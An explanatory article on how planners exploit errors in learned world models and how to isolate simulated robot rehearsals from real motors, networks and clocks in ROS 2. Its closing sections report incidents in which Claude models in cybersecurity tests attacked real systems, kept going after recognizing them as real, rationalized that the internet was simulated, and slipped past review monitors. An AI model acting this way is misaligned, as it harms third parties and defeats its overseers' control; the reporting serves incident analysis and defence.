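Sometimes a world model's errors don't cancel out. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) compares the real scores of a program playing Pong with the scores predicted by DIAMOND, the world model in which it had learned to play. The predictions were too high by about 12 points per 1,000 steps, and in 48 runs they were never too low. One would expect such a one-sided error if the program had learned to favour actions that the model overrates.

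### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even with a one-step rollout, choosing the best of many candidates favours those that the simulator scores too highly. If all the candidates are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the winner is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, its score is too high by 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. If the error in the predicted final distance to the goal has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the best-looking of 1,000 plans will end, on average, about 3.2 cm further from the goal than predicted. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

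Candidates differ in true quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If true quality has a standard deviation of τ across candidates and the score errors have a standard deviation of σ, and both are normally distributed, the real share of the lead averages τ²/(τ² + σ²). That share is 80% when τ is twice σ and 20% when τ is half σ. A search is therefore fairly safe while it compares very different plans, but becomes less safe as it narrows to similar ones.

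An error that affects all candidates equally does not change their ranking. For example, a simulator that puts every outcome 2 cm too close to the goal still ranks the plans correctly. But even a small difference in error between candidates can reverse a close ranking. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves this with two actions. In one version of its example, the actions succeed in 50% and 49% of cases, but the model predicts 50% and 51%. A planner would choose the worse action, though its success rate would be only one percentage point lower.

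The loss can be far larger when a search keeps moving towards the model's errors. This is called model exploitation, in which a search or learning process settles on actions that score well only because of errors in the simulator. It does not require an attacker, and *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that it does not require a particular search method either. It can happen whenever a search concentrates on errors that are rare in the training data.

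### The cross-entropy method

Many robots with world models, including those that ran V-JEPA 2-AC, use the cross-entropy method to search for actions. With the settings commonly used for DINO-WM, it works as follows:

1. The program starts with a normal distribution over action sequences, defined by a mean sequence and a spread around it.
2. It draws 300 sequences from this distribution.
3. It runs each sequence in the simulator and computes its cost, usually the distance between the predicted final state and the goal.
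4. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
5. It sets the new mean and spread to those of the 30 survivors.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has completed 30 rounds, then returns the final mean as the plan.

This takes 9,000 rollouts for one plan. The distribution starts wide and narrows as the survivors become more alike.

The method copes fairly well with an isolated error. Suppose a robot has to choose how far to push a block, and the right distance is 10 cm. The first distribution has a mean of 5 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the simulator wrongly gives pushes of around 18 cm an excellent score. Only one or two of the first 300 pushes will be that long, while about 30 will be within a centimetre of the right distance. The survivors have a mean of about 10.5 cm and a spread of about 2 cm, so the next round will probably contain no push near 18 cm. An error that changes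 gradually is more dangerous, because each round's survivors can be a little further in the wrong direction.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a similar method. It averages all the candidates, weighting each in proportion to exp(−cost/λ), rather than keeping a fixed number of them. A low λ puts almost all the weight on the best-looking candidate, which makes the selection more aggressive.

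### When more search makes the plan worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested how continuing the search affects a plan. In their Wall task, an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room, and DINO-WM predicts the outcome of 25 actions in five blocks of five. The cross-entropy method solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, but only 39% after the usual 30 and 28% after 60. Between rounds 11 and 30, the plans' predicted scores kept improving while their true scores got worse. The planner results in this section all come from simulators standing in for the real world, so they do not show how often this happens on physical robots.

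The researchers ran the planner once on each problem and, after every round, executed its current plan from the original starting state. They then counted the problems that an earlier plan solved but the final plan did not. On Wall, the planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122, or 52%. Wherever the researchers could compare a working plan with the failing one that replaced it, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. They call the share of solved problems lost in this way the "adversarial rate", by analogy with images optimized until a classifier is confidently wrong about them.

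They applied the test to thirteen combinations of task, world model and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. These seven included all three world models and both planners. The other six lost at most 8%, so their final plans were mostly sound.

Part of the reason is that late rounds compare similar plans. On Wall, the researchers executed 50 candidates from a single round to measure how much of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost. The share was 85% at round 10 but had fallen to 44% by round 20, when the planner was choosing mostly on model error.

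Much of that error came from a mistake in the training data. In the published Wall recordings, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it predicted only half the true change in position, and the search found plans with actions that were too large. The model's error on validation data looked normal, presumably because those recordings had the same mistake. Limiting actions to the range in the training data lowered the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. In Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the planner lost 16% of its solved problems with or without this limit, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

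Searches that follow gradients can also go wrong. They adjust each action based on how a small change to it would alter the predicted cost. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked such a search on a maze task. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90, while the gap between true and predicted error nearly doubled. They then had the model rank sets of eight plans. It picked the truly best plan 27% of the time when the plans were recorded action sequences, but only 12% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from long searches. The model could therefore be somewhat useful for comparing ordinary plans but useless for comparing plans that a search had optimized using its predictions.

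Other results are more reassuring. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues found a large gap between predicted and true cost on PointMaze with gradient search but practically none with the cross-entropy method. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding that the cross-entropy method lost no problems on PointMaze, but the result does not carry over to Wall. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that several planners were overoptimistic by nearly the same amount, and no evidence that adding gradients to a sampling planner made it exploit the model more. A team can't tell from the type of planner alone whether it will exploit a particular model.

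### Why novelty scores miss the bad plans

One safeguard is to reject plans whose predicted states look unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this novelty on problems the planner had already solved, to see whether they could be used to separate plans that still worked from plans that now failed. They measured the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more novel than a random working one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

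The scores failed because the search looked for plans whose predicted final state matched the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image, much like those in the training data. A failing plan therefore has a normal predicted final state, but the robot doesn't reach it.

This is a reason to be cautious about Hansen and Wang's warning signals, which they tested on recorded actions rather than actions a planner had chosen for their low predicted cost.

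### Reading the actions back from the predicted states

A novelty score for a plan's predicted states ignores the plan's actions. If the planned action is "move 5 cm to the right" but the predicted states show a movement of 2 cm, something is wrong, even if each state looks normal. Tian and colleagues' round-trip check tests for this kind of mismatch.

They trained a small network, g, on real recordings to infer the robot's actions from two consecutive states. During planning, the network reads the actions back from each pair of predicted states ẑ_t and ẑ_(t+1). The mismatch r is the average over all the blocks in the plan of

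‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_(t+1)) − s_t‖²,

where s_t is the sum of the planned actions in block t. The planner then minimizes

predicted cost + β × (σ_c/σ_r) × r.

Here σ_c and σ_r are the standard deviations of the cost and the mismatch among the current candidates, and scaling by them puts the two on the same scale. The weight β is the only setting to choose.

The network predicts the sum of the five actions because the two states do not determine each action individually. Moves of 3, −1, 2, 0 and 1 cm end in the same place as five moves of 1 cm. On a second navigation task, TwoRoom, a network could predict the sum almost perfectly but did no better on the individual actions than guessing their average. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had already used predictions of each action, and reports better planning with four world models on six tasks. When Tian and colleagues applied that target to blocks of five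 actions, success on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.64. With the sum, it rose to 0.76, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 10%. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

The table shows all thirteen combinations, run without replanning. CEM is the cross-entropy method. For MPPI, the share of lost problems is for its average plan, while the success rates are for a plan sampled from its candidates.

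| Task | World model | Planner | Solved problems lost | Success, planner alone | Success, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
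| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check raised success in all seven combinations that lost many problems but lowered it in five of the other six, so the lost problems are worth measuring before adding the check. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first test. Executing a plan for each problem after each of 30 rounds would take 1,500 runs, which is easy in a physics engine but laborious on a robot. Testing only after rounds 5, 10, 20 and 30 would reduce this to 200.

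A plan can also pass the check and still fail. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ATM* that a network can easily recover actions from a model's predictions using a rule that doesn't hold for real transitions. They recommend training one network to recover actions from real transitions and another from predicted ones, then testing each on both. The check could also miss a grasp that the model wrongly predicts, because the arm's movement can reveal the action whether or not the cup moves with it.

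### When theory allows exploitation

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it predicts that policy B does better than policy A when A really does better. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

The paper's main theorem covers any set of policies that contains at least one policy together with all small adjustments to it. On such a set, a model either ranks all the policies exactly as they rank in reality, rates them all the same, or reverses the order of at least one pair. This is because if the small adjustments that improve a policy in reality are not the same as those that improve it in the model, some adjustment will help in the model and do harm in reality. If the helpful adjustments are the same everywhere, so are the rankings. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

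The theorem does not cover a robot that chooses from a short fixed list, like the corridor robot with its 18 target points. The paper offers no general guarantee for such lists either. It shows that conditions ensuring that a safe imperfect reward function exists do not ensure that a safe imperfect model exists.

Since many reversals are trivial, the paper also asks when a model can reverse a pair by more than some tolerance ε, measured both in reality and in the model. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. No reversal larger than ε is possible up to a horizon of

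H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The horizon here is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 6 steps when δ = 0.04. A rougher rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10 and 5. Making the model four times as accurate therefore only about doubles the safe horizon.

These are worst-case limits. In one of the paper's small examples, the largest reversal is 0.66, while the formula allows up to 8.79. The formula also applies only when the numbers of states and actions are finite, and δ ignores how far apart two states are. If the model predicts one definite next state and is wrong by a millimetre, δ is 1, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is 2 steps. For a robot arm, the bound on compounding error is more informative because it accounts for the size of the error.

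Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, ask how hard a planner may search among the candidates it already has. Let σ be the spread of the score errors across these candidates. If the planner picks at random from the best k of N, they prove that it can be sure of a real gain only when

predicted gain > σ √(N/k − 1).

With 256 candidates and normally distributed scores, the top candidate scores about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, and the square root is about 16. A gain is therefore certain only if the spread of the errors is less than 18% of the spread of the scores. If the planner instead picks from the best 64, the predicted gain drops to about 1.3 standard deviations, but the square root drops to 1.7, so a gain is certain with errors up to about 73% of the score spread. If the errors spread at least as widely as the scores, no way of choosing among the candidates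 guarantees a gain.

Their experiments used a score learned from human preferences and planned in the true simulator, so every failure came from the score. Searching harder cut the true result by up to 76%. In one task with human labels, the planner opened a drawer in 0 of 20 runs, although the simple controller that supplied its starting plan opened it in 10 of 10. The learned score still agreed with 75% to 97% of the held-out test labels. The safest remedy was a rule that set the strength of the search from 100 ranked pairs of plans. It kept 86% to 94% of the simple controller's result on two tasks, so the robot would have done slightly better on them without searching.

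### Comparing the remedies

Stopping the search earlier saves computing time and can raise success. On Wall, a stopping point chosen on separate problems raised success from 0.39 to 0.56. It helped less on Cube (0.64 to 0.68) and not at all on TwoRoom, so the right number of rounds has to be found by testing on the task itself. Tripling the number of candidates brought no significant gain.

On Wall, the planner's first plan solved 54% of the problems when the search stopped after 10 rounds, and replanning once raised this to 88%. A failed first attempt does no damage in a simulator, but a real robot might already have dropped a cup, so the success rate of the first plan matters too.

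Robots that replan often use short rollouts, which limit compounding error but may be too short to reach the goal. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested this in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*. With a perfect simulator and five-step rollouts, success fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps ahead to twenty. With a learned model and a distant goal, replanning after every step raised success only from 23% to 30%. Giving the planner intermediate goals five steps ahead raised it to 76%, but these goals came from an expert's run of the same task, which a robot would not normally have.

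Another option is to let a program trained on real behaviour propose candidate actions, and use the world model only to choose among them. Liu and colleagues found that choosing from 100 such proposals gave a lower true error (20.2) than their gradient search did at any number of steps they tested. In Alrasheed and colleagues' experiments, choosing from eight proposals raised a robot controller's success rate from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because none of the proposals were good.

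An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. The planner penalizes an action when their predictions for it differ, on the assumption that they will disagree where data are scarce. Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with five predictors and reached 0.61. All five had learned from the same wrong position labels, which probably limited the benefit. Bakshi and Bose also had mixed results with ensembles.

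Adversarial training changes the model instead of the search. For each recorded step, Agrawal and colleagues looked for the small changes to the state and action that would most increase the prediction error, then trained the model to predict the original next state from the altered inputs. This made the predicted cost change more smoothly as the actions changed. With gradient search and replanning, success rose from 80% to 96% on Wall, from 68% to 98% on PointMaze and from 42% to 76% on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. The search took about a tenth as long as the cross-entropy method. However, the training assumes that small changes in an action don't matter, which is risky when the model has to predict whether a gripper just catches or just misses a handle.

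In the same study, retraining on the planner's own trajectories brought no improvement on Wall or PushT, even though it seems like a more direct fix. Bakshi and Bose found that collecting labels for the planner's own trajectories was the most effective remedy. The first result concerns errors in predicting motion, while the second concerns errors in judging it.

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the same 148 Wall problems, with the cross-entropy method and no replanning:

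| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39 |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 0.52 |
| Stop the search early | 0.56 |
| Penalize disagreement in an ensemble | 0.61 |
| Read back each action | 0.64 |
| Read back the sum of each block | 0.76 |
| Retrain with positions corrected by the simulator | 0.82 |
| Retrain with positions read from the images | 0.85 |

Correcting the data worked best, though the difference between 0.76 and 0.82 could be due to chance. The exploited plans can help a team find such mistakes. On Wall, many of them used unusually large actions, which pointed to the quantity the model had learned wrongly.

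## Isolating the rehearsal from motors, live data and networks

A planner using the cross-entropy method may try 9,000 imagined action sequences to find one plan, and many of them end with a collision or a dropped cup. If the rehearsal is connected to the real motors, the robot may carry out actions that the planner would have rejected and that no execution gate has checked.

The most obvious leak is a rehearsed command reaching the real motors. A rehearsal can also feed simulated sensor readings or clock time into the robot's estimate of its real state, take computing power that the live controller needs, or send real requests to outside services, such as calling a lift. Blocking one of these leaks usually doesn't block the others.

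### A simulated and a real arm on the same channel

ROS 2 is a widely used open-source framework in which a robot's software runs as separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages on named channels, called topics. Every node that subscribes to a topic receives every message on it, and the sender does not have to specify the recipients. A simulated arm can therefore easily replace a real one by subscribing to the same topic, with no change to the planner.

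Suppose a real arm takes its target angles from a topic called /arm/command and reports its measured angles on /joint_states. A developer adds a simulated arm for rehearsals, using the same configuration files and network. The planner then rehearses turning the elbow to 1.2 radians (69°), which makes the simulated arm hit the table. The real arm receives the same command and hits the table too, since nothing in the message shows that it was meant only for the simulation.

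The symptom is easy to see if someone is watching the real arm. If the arm's motors are off, or it is in another room, the fault can go unnoticed until somebody switches the arm on. A developer can find the fault earlier by listing the subscribers to /arm/command, which would show two arms instead of one.

ROS 2's *The ROS_DOMAIN_ID* explains that nodes on the same numbered domain discover each other automatically, while nodes on different domains cannot communicate. Every node uses domain 0 by default, so the simulated and real arms can find each other without any special setup. The simplest barrier is to give the rehearsal a different domain ID from the real arm.

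Keeping the real arm off domain 0 is also safer. If the real arm is on domain 5 and the rehearsal on domain 20, a simulator started without the setting defaults to domain 0, where there is no real arm. A live program started without the setting also fails to connect, which is inconvenient but doesn't move the arm.

Domain IDs work by assigning network ports, and the ranges can overlap. The port numbers in the documentation follow a simple rule. Domain d starts at port 7400 + 250d, and its processes, numbered p = 0, 1, 2 and so on, each use two ports starting at

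7400 + 250d + 10 + 2p.

Domain 1 therefore starts at port 7650 and domain 2 at port 7900. The 121st process on domain 1 has p = 120, so it also uses port 7900. According to the ROS 2 documentation, more than 120 processes on one computer may spill over into another domain. Few robots run that many, but a planner that rehearsed 30 candidates in parallel, with five processes for each, would run 150. Processes spill over only into higher-numbered domains, so the rehearsal should have a higher domain number than the real arm. It should not use 101, the highest ID the documentation recommends, because on Linux that domain has room for only 54 processes before they reach ports that the operating system uses for other purposes.

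A domain ID prevents accidental connections but not deliberate ones, since any program can join by setting the same number. Running the simulator in a container, a package that separates a program's files from the rest of the computer, does not solve this. In an example from the documentation of Advantech, a maker of industrial computers, a node inside a container can communicate with one outside it because both use domain 42. In *Restricting communication between robots*, a discussion on the ROS developers' forum, one participant calls physically separate networks safe but costly. Another prefers a separate virtual private network for each robot, because users must then authenticate before they can send it anything. The robot maker PAL Robotics says in *Set up the ROS_DOMAIN_ID in ROS 2* that it supplies a messaging configuration that makes topics inaccessible from outside.

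### Removing the motor driver from the rehearsal

A substitute motor driver is another barrier, and it works even if the networks are connected. The ROS 2 component ros2_control links controllers to motors, and one line in the robot's description file sets which driver it loads. ros2_control's *Mock Components* describes a substitute driver that copies each command into the measured state. If a controller commands the elbow to turn to 1.2 radians, the mock driver reports an angle of 1.2 radians, and no motor receives the command. Developers can use it to check that the planner, controllers and displays work together before they use any hardware. One option turns off the copying, to imitate a robot that suddenly stops sending feedback.

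The mock driver does not simulate physics, so it would report 1.2 radians even if the elbow had to pass through the table. It can test the connections but cannot replace the simulator. To rehearse contact, the controllers can use a driver that exchanges commands and joint angles with a physics engine over topics. The ROS 2 documentation suggests using an if-else statement in the robot's description to switch between this driver and the mock one.

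A switch like this is convenient, but it is dangerous if one option is the real driver, because a single wrong value then connects the rehearsal to the motors. The topic-based driver can cause the same accident if the real arm subscribes to its command topic. It is safer to give the rehearsal its own description file that doesn't mention the real driver, and to keep that driver and any password or key for the motor controller out of the sandbox. A wrong setting then produces an error message instead of a movement.

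The rehearsal still needs the real arm's current angles as its starting state s₀. Another contributor to *Restricting communication between robots* suggests using separate domains connected by bridges that expose only selected parts of one to the other. For rehearsal, the bridge should copy the joint angles from the live domain into the sandbox once at the start of each run, and carry no topics back. A continuous stream of real angles would get mixed up with the simulated ones. The bridge belongs to both domains, so it is the one program that could connect them by mistake, and it should be short enough to check line by line.

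The sandbox also has to send the result of the rehearsal to the live controller. If the controller keeps its own list of candidate actions, the sandbox only needs to return a candidate's number, its score and whether it passed. Returning a motor command would reopen the path to the motors that the other barriers closed. A planner that invents new action sequences has to return the sequence itself. The live controller should accept it only as a list of numbers with the expected length and range, and the sequence should still have to pass the execution gate.

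### Imagined readings and simulated time

Blocking simulated commands from reaching the motors does not protect the real arm if both arms still publish on /joint_states. Suppose the real elbow is at 0.5 radians and the simulated one is at 1.2. A state estimator that averages the two gets 0.85, which is wrong for both arms. One that uses the latest message jumps between 0.5 and 1.2. If the live controller is set to hold the elbow at 0.5 and reads 1.2, it pushes the real elbow 0.7 radians away from its target.

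When simulated data leaks into the live system, the arm on the operator's screen usually flickers between two poses. Slower leaks, such as MetaToto's imagined landmarks, are harder to notice because each false entry looks plausible. Separate domains and one-way copying prevent both problems. As a further precaution, the simulator can label every message so that the live estimator rejects it.

A simulator often needs its own clock so that it can run faster than real time, pause or restart. In ROS 2, the simulator publishes its time on the /clock topic, and any node with use_sim_time enabled follows that topic instead of the computer's clock. If a developer copies this setting into a live node that shares a domain with the simulator, the simulator controls that node's time. In an exercise in NVIDIA's *ROS 2 Clock* tutorial, a single message typed by hand changes the subscriber's time to 1.2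 seconds.

A wrong clock can disable safety checks without causing an error. Suppose the live estimator rejects camera images more than 0.1 seconds old, and calculates an image's age by subtracting its time stamp from the current time. Computers usually count time in seconds since 1970, so an image from late 2026 has a stamp of about 1.8 billion. If the estimator's clock reads 1.2, the calculated age is about minus 1.8 billion seconds. This is less than 0.1, so the estimator accepts the image, and it would also accept an image from a camera that froze an hour ago.

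Restarting a simulation sets its clock back, and ROS 2's design document *Clock and Time* makes developers responsible for ensuring that their programs can handle such jumps. Many programs cannot, according to *About clock*, another forum discussion. A program that changes timelines generally has to discard everything it has stored, because its history belongs to the old timeline. The discussion also explains that simulated time needs an explicit setting because, if nodes switched automatically whenever they received a simulated clock, a brief interruption would send them back to real time and then to simulated time again. The first versions of ROS time had no such setting, and its developers soon added one because the systems were much harder to use without it.

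Sharing the simulated clock is also inaccurate when the simulation runs fast. The design document notes that the error grows with both the network delay and the speed of the simulation. At the corridor simulator's 600 times real time, a delay of 5 milliseconds would put a listener's clock

0.005 s × 600 = 3 s

behind. All the programs that follow a fast rehearsal's clock should therefore run on the same computer as the simulator, or the simulation should slow down.

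Live nodes should have simulated time off by default and should not start if it is on. No program should publish /clock on the live domain during operation, so any message there can trigger an alarm. Timers that halt the robot when commands or sensor readings stop arriving should use an internal computer clock that no message can change. *ROS 2 Time Semantics Runtime Contract*, a set of engineering notes, includes a useful check that these timers still expire when the simulated clock is paused.

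### A live controller without enough computing time

Even if a rehearsal sends the robot no messages, it can interfere by using processor time that the live controller needs. Suppose the controller corrects an arm's motion every millisecond. The planner then starts 30 simulations on the same computer, which occupy all the processor cores, and the controller has to wait 100 milliseconds to run. If the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s and the motors keep following the last command, it travels 5 cm without correction.

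If rehearsals interfere with motor control, the robot moves jerkily while they run. The average interval between commands barely reflects this, because the controller should send 600,000 commands in ten minutes, and a single gap of 100 milliseconds would raise the average by less than 0.0002 milliseconds. Engineers therefore have to record the longest gap.

The usual way to keep the rehearsal from delaying the live controller is to run them on separate processor cores. Linux can confine the rehearsal to certain cores and keep other programs off the controller's cores. The rehearsal also needs a memory limit, because a computer that runs out of memory may slow down every program or shut some of them down. Even separate cores share the connection to memory and heat the same chip, which may slow down when it gets hot, so the team still has to measure the controller's timing under full load.

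Graphics processors need the same care, because a world model such as V-JEPA 2-AC can keep one busy for many seconds while it plans. If the program that detects people runs on the same processor, its results may arrive late. With a delay of one second, a person walking at 1.4 m/s is 1.4 m from where the robot places them. A second graphics processor is the simplest protection if the robot moves near people.

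Running the simulation on a separate computer, as in the pepper-mill and corridor experiments, isolates the rehearsal most cleanly from the live controller. If that computer stalls, the robot stops receiving predictions, but its live controller keeps running.

### Calls to outside services and leftovers from earlier runs

A physics engine simulates the robot's wheels and the walls around it, but not the program's other actions, such as sending network requests. Suppose a hospital robot has a skill called "go to the third floor", which drives to the lift and then calls it over the building's network. In a rehearsal, the driving is simulated, but the call still goes over the real network, so the lift comes. A planner that rehearsed 30 variations of the skill twice a second could send 60 calls a second.

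If a rehearsed call reaches the real lift, the robot's own records may look normal because the call succeeded. Staff in another department notice the problem when the lift keeps stopping at an empty floor. A simulated door command, purchase or message to staff would cause similar problems if it reached a real system.

The sandbox should block all outgoing connections unless someone has explicitly allowed them. Local stand-ins can answer the calls a skill needs to make. A stand-in for a lift should sometimes answer late or report that the lift is out of order, or the planner will learn to expect that lifts always come promptly. Passwords and access keys for the real services should stay outside the sandbox, so that any request that gets through is still unauthorised.

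State can also leak from one run to the next. If the first candidate knocks over a cup and the simulator does not reset, the second candidate starts with the cup on its side and gets an inaccurate score. Maps, temporary files and stored predictions can carry over in the same way. Each run should start from a fresh, read-only copy of the scene and end by deleting everything except the result. Designers who want to keep simulated experience for training can export it separately, labeled with its source.

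### When people mistake one mode for the other

The people operating a robot can also be wrong about whether a command is simulated. ROS 2 makes this mistake easier to make than its predecessor did, because its nodes find each other automatically. In *Restricting communication between robots*, a developer calls it a "radical and potentially dangerous change" that someone following their first tutorial could affect another person's simulation or physical robot. The day before writing this, the developer had shut down some nodes while working from home but still seemed to see them running. The running nodes belonged to a colleague whose home computer was on the same company network.

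That mix-up harmed nobody, but it shows that operators can learn little from a list of running programs about where each one is running. A developer who assumes all the arms on the list are simulated might send a test movement to a real one.

The opposite mistake, sending the simulation a command meant for the real robot, is just as serious. If an operator sees a real arm heading for a colleague and presses "stop" on the screen, the command may stop only the simulated arm while the real one keeps moving. This is a good reason for the emergency stop to be a physical button wired to the motor power, with no connection to the simulation.

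Different names and colours for the two modes help, provided the display gets its information from the hardware. A label taken from a settings file will still read "simulation" when the setting is wrong. A serial number read from the motor drivers is better evidence. Joint angles also offer a rough check, because the mock driver by default reports exactly the angle commanded, while a real arm lags slightly and its readings fluctuate. A physics engine can imitate both effects, so this check can only tell a real arm from a mock one.

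### AI agents in a test environment that was not closed

The best-documented recent cases of this confusion involve software agents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations.

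The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another computer in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and the models had no internet access. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, a configuration error had left the machines connected to the internet without either company knowing. The models did not need to break out of the test environment, and Axios corrected its report *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point.

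Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. In all four of its runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, but it carried on. It obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact.
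- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry. Its written reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose data the model went on to access.
- An unreleased research model broke into a real company's application, later concluded that it was real, and stopped.

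Anthropic began the review on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day and notified the organizations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. In its July account, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as their developers intend), since the models had received false information about where they were.

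### The September revision

Anthropic changed this assessment on 9 September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the models' reasoning more closely. The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. The first search had missed it, so the company scanned about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

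The company now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

The clearest evidence of bias came from showing each system response that Mythos 5 had received, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of these responses to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only three of them, about 1%, as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%. Mythos 5 could therefore recognize a real system, but it rarely did so once it was committed to a course of action.

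The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the software, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still continued in about 45% of replays, much as before. The model stopped publishing by the original route in every replay only when it was told unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

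Instructions worked better, but their effect soon weakened. Without a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task, the model never stopped. When the researchers inserted the reminder as the last thing the model read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. That share fell to 55% when the model had taken one more turn since the reminder, 45% after two and 40% after three.

Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When the researchers replayed the run from shortly before that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. After they added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its original target was offline.

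These percentages come from edited transcripts, and another model often supplied the simulated responses and judged the results. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the exact rates. The differences are large enough to support the main conclusion that a model's claim to be in a simulation is weak evidence of what it will do outside one.

### What Anthropic changed

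Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to use several layers, and follows the same rules itself. Tests run without internet access by default, the only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

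The prompt now has to state which systems the model may use and phrase limits as instructions. If a cable is in the wrong socket, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model whose target is offline will often try to finish another way. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model exceeds its limits. Anthropic's own monitor blocks such actions before they take effect.

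How well a monitor works depends on what it examines. In Anthropic's September tests, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but another set, which reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows that an accurate prompt would not have been enough. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

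Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around access restrictions during tests and internal work. The company considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

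### What carries over to robots

Two competent companies each believed that an environment was closed, and neither had checked. A robotics team can make the same mistake with a domain ID, a driver setting or a network cable, particularly if one company builds the simulator and another operates the robot.

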